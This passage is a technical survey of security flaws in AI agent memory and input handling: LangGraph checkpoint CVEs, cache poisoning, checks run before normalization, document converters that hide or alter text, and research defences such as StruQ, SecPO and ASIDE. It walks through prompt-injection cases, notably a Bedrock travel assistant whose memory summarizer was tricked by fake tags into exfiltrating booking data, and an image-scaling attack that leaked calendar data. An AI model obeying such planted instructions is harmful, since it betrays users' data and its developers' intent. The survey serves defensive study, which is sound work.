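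Sources disagree about which version fixes the decoder flaw. Porat's summary and GitLab both give `langgraph` 1.0.10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* gives its pre-release, 1.0.10rc1. Porat's timeline instead gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, released on 5 March 2026. These are separate packages, so both may be right, and updating both is the cautious choice. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*, the official record, states that no patch is public. The OSV entry repeats this statement but also lists a fixed version, so the statement probably predates the release.

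| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 (JSON fallback) | The agent saves the attacker's data in a checkpoint | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 (SQLite query) | Control of the filter's names | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 (Redis query) | Control of the filter's names | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-27794 (pickle in the cache) | Write access to a cache that the developer has turned on | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |
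| CVE-2026-28277 (msgpack decoder) | Write access to the store, or a query flaw like those above | `langgraph` 1.0.10 and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-48775 (JSON loading) | Write access to the store | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

### Why fallback formats are risky

LangGraph's serializer could rebuild objects from JSON, msgpack and pickle, and LangChain has fixed a flaw involving each format. Two of the three were fallbacks for the rare cases in which the main format failed.

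A program may rarely fall back to a weaker format when it saves, but its loader must always accept that format because any record might use it. The loader chooses how to read each record from the record's label. An attacker who can write to the store can therefore add a record in the weaker format and label it accordingly, without having to make the main format fail. The weakest format the loader accepts limits the store's safety, even if the program has never used that format.

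Removing a format is also slow, because people want their old checkpoints to keep working. LangChain deprecated saving in the JSON mode in November 2025, but the last flaw in the table, which was disclosed more than seven months later, was in the code that loads JSON. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), someone who altered a stored checkpoint could make LangGraph rebuild objects that the application didn't expect. The advisory reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and LangChain knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing installations.

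The program could instead do without a fallback and either replace the malformed character before saving or stop with an error. Stopping is annoying if the agent has been working for hours, but replacing a character would do little harm for most agents.

### Eleven flaws in six frameworks

On 5 August 2026, Porat and Shahar Tal, also of Check Point, presented eleven flaws in agent frameworks at Black Hat USA, a security conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Vaughan, 2026) lists six affected frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Tal gave higher totals, 21 reported findings and 12 CVE numbers, in the Nexus Podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. The counts are hard to reconcile because at least two of the flaws presented had no CVE number at the time.

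Programmers have known about most of these kinds of flaws for decades. Tal told the podcast that unsafe deserialization turned up repeatedly, in more than one framework, and that most of the fixes were simple, such as adding a missing check. Not every flaw involved memory. For example, CrewAI's developers used a library function to extract text from PDF files, and Tal doubts they realized that it also processed the files' fonts and images with an old, flawed parser.

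The case most relevant to memory was in Microsoft Agent Framework. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Register, describes an attack that began with prompt injection. Content from one user caused the framework to save hostile data in a checkpoint. When another user rewound the session, the framework loaded the checkpoint and the data could run as code on the server. Microsoft strengthened the framework against this attack and paid a $10,000 bounty, but it didn't issue a CVE number because the framework had not yet reached general release. Without a CVE number, developers who still run an early version may have trouble finding out about the flaw.

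Tal argues that few of the agent failures reported this year will be the model's fault. The LangGraph attack supports this view because it didn't involve a model. The Microsoft attack supports it less, because it needed both a successful prompt injection and a loader that executed the content it loaded.

### Should a framework trust its own store?

Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* pays researchers who report flaws. Since June 2026, it has excluded reports about pickle in Agent Framework that require the attacker to already have write access to the checkpoint storage, which the rules call "a trusted data channel". Microsoft considers a break-in to that storage a failure of the installation, not a flaw in the framework.

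This view has some merit. Every program has to trust something, and nobody would report it as a vulnerability that a person who can edit a program's source code can change what the program does. LangChain seems to agree in part. In its advisory for CVE-2026-48775, as reproduced by GitLab, LangChain notes that write access to the store usually means a serious incident has already happened. It still fixed the flaw, to limit what an attacker could do next.

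LangChain's approach seems better. Someone who can write to a store may not control the server, especially if several services share the store. Running code on the server would give them that control, along with the passwords stored on it. Attackers also haven't always needed write access. In CVE-2025-64439 and the Microsoft case, the agent itself saved the hostile data, and Porat's attack on SQLite worked without any hostile data being saved.

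Microsoft's rule excludes only attacks that require prior write access, so the attack with the rewound session would probably still qualify. The rule is reasonable for deciding who gets paid, but it would be a poor guide to designing a framework, particularly one that uses pickle. Tal recalled in the Nexus Podcast interview that Microsoft had replaced the framework's serialization with "pickle or something like that". If so, the framework's safety depends heavily on keeping malicious records out of the store.

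### Reusing cached answers

A cached record can deserialize safely and still be the wrong answer for the person who receives it, a problem that a better decoder won't solve.

Suppose an airline has an agent that answers customers' questions, and many customers ask whether they can bring a cat on board. Running a model each time costs money, so the airline caches the answers. The simplest kind of cache uses exact matching. The program computes a key from the question, such as a checksum, and returns the stored answer if the same key comes up again. LangGraph's cache for steps works similarly, and the developer can set a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the example in OSV's advisory.

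Exact matching is predictable, but whether it returns the right answer depends on what the key includes. If the key covers only the words of the question, two customers who ask "How many points do I have?" will get the same number.

It also misses a lot, because people rarely phrase a question the same way twice. Some caches therefore match by similarity of meaning. They turn each question $q$ into a list of numbers $e(q)$, as a vector database does, and reuse the answer to an earlier question $q'$ if

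$$\frac{e(q) \cdot e(q')}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(q')\|} \geq \tau$$

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The developer chooses the threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold saves more money but leads to more wrong answers. No threshold is completely safe, because similar questions can have different answers. "Can I bring my cat to Dublin?" and "Can I bring my cat to Berlin?" are nearly the same question, but the two cities may have different rules for bringing in animals.

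An attacker can exploit either kind of cache by getting the agent to read a page with false information and then asking a question that depends on it. The cache would store the answer and return it to other customers who ask the same question. With similarity matching, it would also return the answer to people who phrase the question differently. No model has to read the hostile page again to return the cached answer, so a filter that scans incoming pages would not check the page again.

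To prevent these mistakes, the program has to bind each answer to the conditions under which it was correct:

| Bind the answer to | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The user, or a group with the same rights | A customer hears that their cat flies free, which is true only for gold members |
| The sources behind it | The airline learns that a page was false but can't find the answers based on it |
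| The version of the policy | A customer follows last year's rules and can't board |
| An expiry time | A customer hears that there is still room for a cat on a flight that filled up yesterday |

The lookup should include the user and the policy version, so that a mismatch makes the agent work out a new answer. In a cache that matches by meaning, the program still has to compare these two exactly, because a customer who closely resembles a gold member may not be one. The program has to record the sources with the answer instead of including them in the lookup, because which pages the agent will use isn't known until it has answered the question. An expiry time is useful even with the other bindings, since it limits how long a planted answer can survive.

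Customers can share a cached answer that is the same for everyone, such as the general rules on cats. For anything personal, each customer should have a separate cache. Separate caches depend on the underlying system to keep customers apart, and that can fail too. OSV's advisory lists a cache that other customers can reach as one of the ways to exploit LangGraph's pickle fallback. In the Nexus Podcast interview, Tal described a related problem at Cloudflare, which runs many customers' programs on the same machines. The researchers got around the separation between these programs and could read other customers' secrets. That flaw was in the system that runs the code, so no choice of cache key would have prevented it.

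Model providers use a third kind of cache, which stores the results of a model's internal computations. For each piece of text a language model processes, it computes numbers that it needs again for later pieces. In most current models, these numbers depend only on the text up to that point. If thousands of requests begin with the same long instructions, the provider can therefore compute the numbers for those instructions once and reuse them. The model still writes a new reply to each request, so a cache that works correctly doesn't pass one customer's answer to another.

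A cache shared between customers can reveal what one of them sent, because the model replies faster when the opening of a request is already cached. Another customer can send a guess, time the reply and learn whether someone else recently sent the same opening. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, but then it has to process a common opening again for every customer.

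## Format conversion and normalization after the check

Several programs have usually converted a text by the time it reaches an agent's checkpoints and caches. If a filter examined the text before one of those conversions, the agent may store a version that no filter has examined.

Suppose a company's agent keeps notes that all staff can search. Before the agent saves a document, a filter checks for the word "confidential" and holds back any document that contains it. One document contains "conﬁdential", in which the f and the i are a single character, called a ligature. The filter compares characters, so it finds no match. The storage program then normalizes the text by replacing the ligature with two ordinary letters, so the shared notes now contain the word the filter was meant to block.

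Let $x$ be the original data, $f(x)$ the form the check reads, and $g(x)$ the form the agent stores or passes to its model. The check's result applies to $f(x)$, but the agent acts on $g(x)$. The check therefore protects the agent only if every difference between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ is harmless.

Such differences have two main causes. One is checking before normalization. In the company's case, $f(x)$ is the raw text and $g(x)$ is the normalized text, so running the filter after the storage program normalizes the text would be enough. The other cause is parser disagreement, in which two programs read the same bytes by different rules. Running the check later doesn't help here, because nothing changes the file in between. Both programs need to use the same parser, or the checking program has to pass on its parsed result.

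### A web server that decoded too late

MITRE's catalogue entry *CWE-180* describes the error of checking input before normalizing it. In its example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with an approved folder, `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this check but leads out of the approved folder, because `..` means "the folder above". The program should work out the final path first and check that.

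MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. HTML uses `&lt;` to display the character `<`, and `&amp;lt;` to display the text `&lt;`. A program that decodes `&amp;lt;` once gets the harmless text `&lt;`. If another program decodes that text after the check, it gets `<`, which can begin an HTML tag.

Microsoft's web server, IIS, had a flaw of this kind in 2000. IIS was supposed to give visitors only the files in a site's web folders. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000) explains that IIS refused paths that climbed out of those folders, but accepted the same paths if visitors encoded them with certain Unicode characters. It accepted them because it decoded Unicode after checking the path, according to a *Global Information Assurance Certification Paper*. The flaw let visitors run operating system commands on the server, although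 Microsoft (2000) noted that they had only the privileges of an ordinary local user and could reach only the drive that held the web folders.

The patch made IIS reject the malformed addresses. Microsoft had released it two months earlier to fix a different flaw, before learning of this attack, so administrators who had installed it promptly were already protected.

The mistake is still common. Radical Notion's *CWE-180* page counts 39 new vulnerabilities of this type so far in 2026, compared with 3 in 2025, though some of the increase may come from changes in how people classify flaws.

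### When a browser rewrites safe HTML

Webmail services have to display HTML that strangers wrote, so they run it through a sanitizer, a program that removes scripts and other active content. In 2013, Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues showed in *mXSS Attacks* that HTML could be harmless when it left the sanitizer and become harmful in the browser. They called the attack mutation cross-site scripting (mXSS).

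When a web page reads part of its own content back as text, the browser writes out HTML for what it is displaying. Browsers of the time didn't reproduce the original exactly. They dropped empty attributes, changed the case of tag names and sometimes removed quotation marks. These changes were usually harmless, but quotation marks show where a value ends. Without them, the browser could parse part of an image's description as code the next time it read the HTML.

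In many webmail services, opening a hostile email was safe, but clicking "Reply" triggered the attack because the service copied the message into the reply box by serializing it and parsing it again. Heiderich and colleagues found nearly all webmail services vulnerable. Stricter sanitizers were an unattractive fix because the HTML was harmless at the time of the check, and rules strict enough to block it would have broken many websites.

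Browser makers fixed several of these rewriting errors, but differences between parsers remained. HTML inside an SVG drawing follows different parsing rules from HTML elsewhere on the page. SonarSource's *mxss the vulnerability hiding in your code* describes how attackers use this to make a sanitizer and a browser parse the same text differently. The sanitizers they got past include an early version of DOMPurify, which Heiderich maintains. In the talk *mXSS in 2021*, Heiderich still expected the problem to continue.

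An agent that saves a web page as text and parses it again later makes the same mistake as the webmail services. Keeping the structure that the sanitizer approved is safer than converting it to text and relying on the next parser to rebuild the same structure.

### What Unicode normalization can settle

Unicode has several standard forms for text. NFC mostly unifies different encodings of the same character, such as the two ways of storing é. NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of more ordinary ones, such as the ligature in the company's document and full-width letters, which are as wide as Chinese or Japanese characters so that they line up with them.

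| Original | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| conﬁdential (with a ligature) | confidential | A search for the word now finds it |
| Ｔｏｋｙｏ (full-width letters) | Tokyo | A search for the word now finds it |
| 10² | 102 | One hundred becomes one hundred and two |
| 1½ cups | 11⁄2 cups | The recipe needs a lot more flour |
| bаnk (with a Cyrillic а) | bаnk (with a Cyrillic а) | A search for "bank" still fails |

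A filter catches the first two words in the table only if it runs after NFKC. The next two rows show why a program shouldn't apply NFKC indiscriminately.

The last row shows a problem that NFKC doesn't address. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look the same in most fonts, but they are different letters, and Unicode correctly encodes them separately. Flagging words that mix the two alphabets makes more sense than converting every Cyrillic lookalike to its Latin counterpart, which would corrupt Russian text. This check gives only a hint, because it misses words made entirely of lookalikes and flags legitimate product names that mix alphabets. For web addresses, where a lookalike can get past a list of permitted domains, a program can compare the exact characters with an address it already knows.

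NFKC also leaves most invisible characters in place, and many of them have legitimate uses. Persian uses one to stop two letters from joining, and the Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by invisible characters that specify Scotland. A program that deletes all invisible characters will misspell Persian words and replace the Scottish flag with a plain black one.

### How documents become model text

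Agents face the same two problems with whole documents. A browser or word processor renders a file for the screen, while a converter usually extracts the file's text. These tasks overlap a lot, but a file can legitimately contain text that the screen doesn't show, such as image descriptions for blind readers or a presenter's notes.

| Format | What a converter may keep although a reader doesn't see it | What a converter may lose although a reader sees it |
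|---|---|---|
| HTML | Comments, image descriptions, text positioned off the screen | Layout, and text that scripts add |
| PDF | Text on a hidden layer or outside the page | The order of text in columns |
| Office files | Hidden rows, speaker notes | Footers, the displayed form of a number |
| Images | Patterns that appear only when the image shrinks | Fine print |

The difference between the displayed page and the extracted text is clearest in PDF. A PDF file stores character codes, and a font determines the shape drawn for each code. A separate table can map each code to a letter so that people can search and copy the text. The standard does not require the shapes and the table to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways in which the displayed page and the extracted text can differ. Some involve hidden text, which the proposed detector *PhantomLint*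 (2025) tries to find. Others leave everything visible and change only the extracted letters or their order, so a filter for hidden text does not catch them.

Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services and found each exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 differences. They counted a difference if it affected at least one of ten requests, but most of those they counted affected at least eight. When they removed the differences from the same documents, none of 1,260 requests produced the planted answer.

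In office files, formatting can also make a displayed number differ from the stored one. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that stores a budget of 1,000,000 but displays \$1,000, because the cell's format divides by a thousand. Six of the seven spreadsheet converters that Li tested returned the stored number. This difference can mislead a model even in an honest spreadsheet. If a column is headed "in thousands", a person correctly reads a displayed 1,000 as a million, but a model that receives 1,000,000 under the same heading may conclude that the budget is a billion.

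In October 2026, Li tested five kinds of misleading Office file, none containing an instruction, on eight assistants and coding agents. The systems adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy in 64 percent of 400 trials, and the number format alone misled seven of the eight in at least nine trials out of ten. Another file put a pump's pressure limit in the footer, which some converters skip, so an accurate summary can still omit the limit that keeps the pump from bursting.

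### Is the model or the converter responsible?

A better model doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 ways in which an Office file can display one thing and give a converter another. Three Claude models of different strength used the same converters and were exposed to the same 16. In Li's controlled test, three models that received only the converted text gave the false answer every time. One checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the converter had inflated those too, so the figures still added up.

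Agents, however, can choose how to read a file. Li's files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80 percent of trials but Claude Code in only 24 percent, because Claude Code often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. The model can therefore affect the result when it can inspect the file itself, but it can't recover content that a fixed converter has discarded.

It is also hard to pick a safe converter. The Word library python-docx returned only one of the eight hidden constructions that Liu and colleagues tested, but Li found that it also dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers and footers. Converters that keep more text tend to include more hidden text. Upgrading a converter can also change the result. Liu and colleagues found that one release of pandoc ignored a text box placed off the page, while a later release included it.

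Software could instead render each page as an image and have a model read it, but according to Li this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. Liu and Ming observed one web service that resisted their attacks in short PDFs but not in longer ones, perhaps because it switched to text extraction to save money.

### Invisible characters and resized images

Plain text can also contain Unicode characters that a person cannot see on the screen but that a model receives as input. Some of these characters correspond to ordinary letters, and others can be arranged in sequences that represent letters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether five leading models follow instructions hidden in these two ways, with different amounts of help in decoding them. The test includes harmless instructions because it measures whether instructions can be conveyed this way at all.

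Invisible characters don't always survive conversion. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) put 130 of them into a PDF and then extracted the text. With one font 20 survived, and with another only 2 did. Copying text from web posts preserved the hidden information completely. If a program relies on PDF conversion to clean its input, the sender can therefore affect how many invisible characters survive by choosing the font.

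Many AI systems shrink large images before giving them to a model. Shrinking combines many pixels into one, which can create patterns that weren't visible before, such as the wavy bands that sometimes appear on a finely striped shirt in a small photo. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an attacker can design an image so that readable instructions appear only in the smaller version. The security company demonstrated this on several Google products and on Genspark, an AI assistant. In one test, Google's command-line agent sent a user's calendar data to an outside address after the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. Google's Vertex AI Studio made the mismatch harder to notice because it displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one.

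The calendar attack worked because the agent was set to approve every call to an outside tool automatically. A brief news summary from AllMind AI reports that Google considered this a risk for users who turn off safeguards, not a flaw in the default product. Google's answer is reasonable for the stolen data, but it doesn't explain why the model should receive a different image from the one the user sees. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing the user the image the model will receive. It considers user confirmation for sensitive actions a stronger defence, since that also covers instructions that arrive some other way.

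Google (2025) describes more general defences in Gemini, which displays a notice when they have dealt with malicious instructions in a file. These defences help only if they examine the version of the file that the model receives. Similar problems will probably arise beyond resized images, and a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk extended the concern to audio conversion and other preprocessing.

### How converted text gets into memory

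Documents can enter an agent's memory through indexing, in which a program converts each file to text, cuts the text into short pieces and puts them in a searchable store, often a vector database. Later, the agent retrieves a few pieces and usually doesn't open the original file. Nothing in those pieces distinguishes text that was hidden in the file from text that was visible.

Splitting text into pieces is another conversion that can happen after the check. If one piece ends with "The museum is not" and the next begins with "open on Mondays", an agent that retrieves only the second will wrongly tell its user that the museum is open on Mondays.

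Hidden text often reaches this stage. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) is a benchmark for testing search stores with 6,200 web pages, about half of which contain hidden or off-screen text. It uses hiding places that commonly survive indexing, such as image descriptions and invisible characters. Liu and colleagues also traced the default converters in 16 popular open-source projects, including LangChain, to the same few libraries, all of which had returned undisplayed content in their tests. They read the source code but didn't run the complete applications, so their survey shows only which projects may be exposed.

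The other route is a saved note. An agent reads the budget, tells the user that it is a million dollars and saves the figure. The model probably won't copy the invisible characters into its note, but it may well include the information they carried. The note is then ordinary visible text, so a filter for hidden text won't catch it. A user who checks the note against the spreadsheet may see \$1,000 and not know where the million came from.

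The evidence that converted text misleads a model is much stronger for the current session than for later ones. Liu and Ming, Liu and colleagues, and Li mostly asked models about files they had just received, and the calendar attack happened within one session. Li came closest to testing memory by importing misleading files into Notion, an application for storing and editing documents, and then asking about them. Two of the four available models were wrong every time, while one was always right because it also looked at the displayed page. But the models extracted the text when they received the question, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent relies on text it converted weeks earlier. Such an agent would probably do no better, since it would have no page to compare the false text with.

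### Converting once and storing the checked text

A program can avoid most mismatches between the check and the store if it works in this order:

1. Convert the file once, decoding each encoding only once.
2. Normalize the text and cut it into pieces.
3. Check the pieces.
4. Store exactly those pieces, with a checksum, the converter's version and a link to the original file.
5. Load the stored pieces later instead of converting the file again.

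Saving data also converts it, and this conversion can go wrong. For example, a malformed character made LangGraph switch to a weaker format. The program should therefore read each piece of data back after saving it and confirm that nothing has changed.

A program can catch full-width letters and still keep 10² intact, because it can check more forms of a text than it stores. It can store the text in NFC, which preserves the superscript, and run the filter on both that version and an NFKC copy. It must not store a form that it hasn't checked. This approach requires a second check and causes some extra false alarms, which are likely to affect mostly people who write in languages other than English. The program can also allow invisible characters that a language or an emoji needs and flag long runs of the others.

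Checking that the converted text matches the displayed document is harder. After conversion, a filter can search all the text that the model will receive, but it can no longer identify which parts were hidden, because that information was in the formatting. A false number looks like any other number, so detecting it requires comparing the converted text with the displayed page.

Li built a converter called Prism that does this for Office files. It uses the format's published rules to work out what a person would see, and draws the page only when the rules don't settle the result. It removed the misleading content in all five of Li's attacks and in 28 further test documents. Li also wrote those documents, so an attacker who knows how Prism works may do better than these tests suggest. In a separate test, text half a point high got past the part of Prism that works without drawing the page.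 That part takes about half a millisecond per file, but drawing takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

Reproducing the displayed page also discards content people want. In Li's sample of real files, 71 percent of presentations had speaker notes, which an agent would need to help a speaker rehearse. Blocking every file with undisplayed content would be worse, since Liu and colleagues found at least one of their 21 constructions in 17.5 percent of 4,263 ordinary documents.

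Liu and colleagues suggest that converters keep such text and label it with its source and role, though they haven't built this yet. An agent could then store a sentence as a speaker note and use it for a rehearsal, without treating it as something the audience saw. The program would have to store the labels separately from the text, as with records of authority, and keep each piece linked to its label when it splits the text.

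## Fake message boundaries in flattened conversations

A label that records a text's source helps a model only if the text can't imitate the label. Programs usually store conversations in a form that prevents such imitation, but convert them to a form with weaker protection before a model receives them.

### From separate messages to one sequence

Most programs store a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user", "assistant" for the model's replies or "tool" for tool results. The text is in a separate field, so text from a web page can't turn a tool result into a user message.

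A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered pieces into which software divides text, so the list of messages must first become one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat template does this conversion and adds markers to show who sent each message. Different models use different markers, even if they come from the same base model. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

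A flattened conversation is like a play script, in which a name at the start of a line shows who is speaking. If a character reads out a letter and one line of it begins with "KING:", an actor skimming the script may think the king is speaking.

### Reserved tokens and ordinary tags

The printer could avoid this confusion by printing speakers' names in red and everything else in black. Reserved tokens, also called special tokens, work similarly. They are entries in the model's vocabulary that only the chat template should produce. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001. According to *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024), if a web page contains the same characters, software can encode them as six ordinary tokens. The two versions look identical to a person, but the model receives different numbers.

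This protection depends on the software. Willison relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that many programs turned typed characters into the real marker. Hugging Face's library has had a setting to prevent this since August 2023, but programmers who encode text directly have to turn it on.

Developers also add their own tags inside a message, for example to show where a document begins and ends. These tags are ordinary text, so any web page can contain them. Reserved tokens don't protect these tags, because reserved tokens mark only the boundaries between messages.

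### A travel assistant with a planted memory

In October 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how ordinary tags can let a web page write to an agent's memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant they built with Amazon Bedrock Agents that could manage bookings and read websites. The researchers turned on its memory, which was separate for each user, and kept Amazon's default prompt templates. They used Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model and left off Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter.

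When a session ends, Bedrock uses a model to summarize the transcript. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to a year and adds it to the system instructions in the user's later sessions. The default summarization prompt placed the transcript between two text tags, with the summarizer's instructions outside them. The transcript included tool results, so it contained the text of any web page the agent had fetched.

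In the demonstration, the attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link. The page listed national parks and their nearest airports, but it also contained hidden text that imitated the tags. The summarizer treated part of the page as its own instructions and copied the attacker's commands into the summary, which Bedrock saved.

Both the design and the model failed. Bedrock put the page into the prompt without changing the fake tags. Reserved tokens could not have separated the page from the user's words, because the whole transcript was inside one request. The default template also included an instruction not to forget any detail. It required sections on the user's goals and the assistant's actions but allowed others, so the model could put the attacker's commands under a new heading. Bedrock then loaded the summary as system instructions, which gave the attacker's text the same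 authority as the developer's.

A summary of goals and actions hardly needs the full text of a web page. If Bedrock had left tool results out of the transcript, the fake tags would not have reached the summarizer directly. The assistant's replies could still have repeated false information from the page, but would have been less likely to repeat the hidden tags.

### Why the visible conversation looked normal

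The assistant's reply and the summary came from separate requests to the model, with different prompts. The attacker wrote the hidden text for the summarization prompt. The text had nothing to do with the user's question about national parks, so the model left it out of its reply. The summarizer ran only after the session ended, and its output went to memory instead of the screen.

Several days later, the user returned to book a trip, and the assistant made the booking correctly. It also followed the planted memory and sent the booking details to the attacker by including them in the URL of a web page it requested. The user saw only the booking. Bedrock can log prompts and replies and trace an agent's steps, so a developer who checked these records could have found the request.

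### Was Bedrock at fault?

Unit 42 says the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in Bedrock and presents it as an example of prompt injection, a general problem with no complete solution. Amazon said developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock's protections, particularly the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and a default step that screens user input can mitigate this specific attack.

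Unit 42 demonstrated the attack in a single proof of concept and reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The report also doesn't include a test with Guardrails on, which would have been the best evidence for Amazon's position.

The template gets too little attention in both accounts. A developer who accepted Amazon's defaults got a summarizer whose message boundaries a web page could imitate. Amazon could fix that without solving prompt injection in general, because a program can escape tags without judging the text around them. Guardrails, by contrast, has to recognize an attack however it is worded. Unit 42's emphasis on the general problem is reasonable, but its report recommends filters for that problem that its parent company sells.

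### What escaping achieves

Escaping the tags would have been worthwhile, but it might not have stopped the attack. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested escaping with Handlebars, a template language for building web pages and prompts. By default, Handlebars escapes characters that have special meaning in HTML, including angle brackets, but it doesn't escape colons or square brackets, which some prompts use to mark who is speaking.

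Rashidi put instructions with various fake markers into documents and counted how often four models abandoned their task to follow them. GPT-4o mini gave the clearest results:

| Style of fake marker | Markers left intact by escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (angle brackets) | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags (angle brackets) | None | 94% | 75% |
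| Llama 2 (angle and square brackets) | A third | 33% | 0% |
| Speaker's name and a colon | All | 100% | 100% |

Escaping disabled every fake XML tag, but the model still followed the instruction in three quarters of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed almost every instruction even without any markers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed almost none, whatever the marker style. How much escaping helps therefore depends on the model as well as the marker.

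A developer can escape the prompt's own tags, but a model may also treat a near copy of a tag as a real one. LangChain's loader, by contrast, responds only to an exact key.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Mixing commands with other data is an old mistake. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telephone networks, which once used a 2,600 Hz tone, sent on the same channel as the caller's voice, to signal that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

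SQL injection, the flaw that let callers change LangGraph's database queries, has a similar solution. Suppose a library's website inserts an author's name into this query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and can't make sense of the rest. A person who understands SQL could use the same mistake to add a command. With a parameterized query, the program sends a placeholder instead of the name:

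```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The database parses the query first and receives the name separately, so it can search for O'Brien, or for a name that looks like a command, without changing what the query does.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), points out that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far:

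$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are all the tokens in the context, including instructions and web pages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that natural language has no grammar that could fix the instructions in advance. A web page also has to influence the reply for the model to summarize it, and separating the inputs doesn't guarantee that the page will influence only the parts it should.

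### Training models on separate channels

Researchers have nevertheless tried to build something like a parameterized query for language models. StruQ has two inputs, one for the developer's instructions and one for data, and puts reserved tokens between them. It also deletes copies of its markers from the data, repeating until nothing changes, because deleting one copy can create another. For example, deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

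The model must also learn what the two inputs mean. Chen and colleagues trained models on examples where the data sometimes contained an extra instruction that the correct answer ignored. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks that imitated the exact markers succeeded in 96 percent of cases before the defence and in none afterwards. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to optimize its wording still succeeded in 58 percent of cases with the defence in place.

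In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier method for training models to ignore injected instructions, which always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. The models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's request, and sometimes gave an empty reply. Putting about half of the injected instructions at the beginning raised one model's success on ordinary agent tasks from 15.5 to 84.5 percent. The improved model followed few injections in tests with fixed attacks.

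The results were much worse when attackers could keep trying. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of the problem to a rule that keeps the trained model close to the original one. The rule protects the model's general abilities, but it compares the two models on inputs that contain attacks, and the original model often obeys those attacks. SecPO changes the comparison so that the target is

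$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities that a model gives to its possible replies to $x$. The trained model should therefore answer an attacked document as the original model would have answered the same document without the attack. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, which another model improves over 240 attempts for each example.

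The researchers tested the method on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and allowed 800 attempts per case. At least one attempt succeeded in 81.3 percent of cases with the undefended Qwen3.6-27B model, 78.8 percent with Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8 percent with SecPO's. Hundreds of attempts are realistic if an attacker can practise on a copy of the model, so 8.8 percent is still too high for an agent that can spend money. But SecPO's training is a large improvement, and the model lost little or none of its ability on ordinary tasks.

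Other researchers change how the model represents data. Models begin by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a token normally has the same embedding in an instruction as in data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. It splits a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The software chooses which tokens to rotate by their source, so no tag in a web page can undo the rotation.

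This lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one test and from 45 to 36 percent on a harder one, without any training on attacks. *LTBD* (2026) instead trains only the boundary tokens and leaves the model unchanged, so a defence can be added without altering the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### Why models obey correctly labelled data

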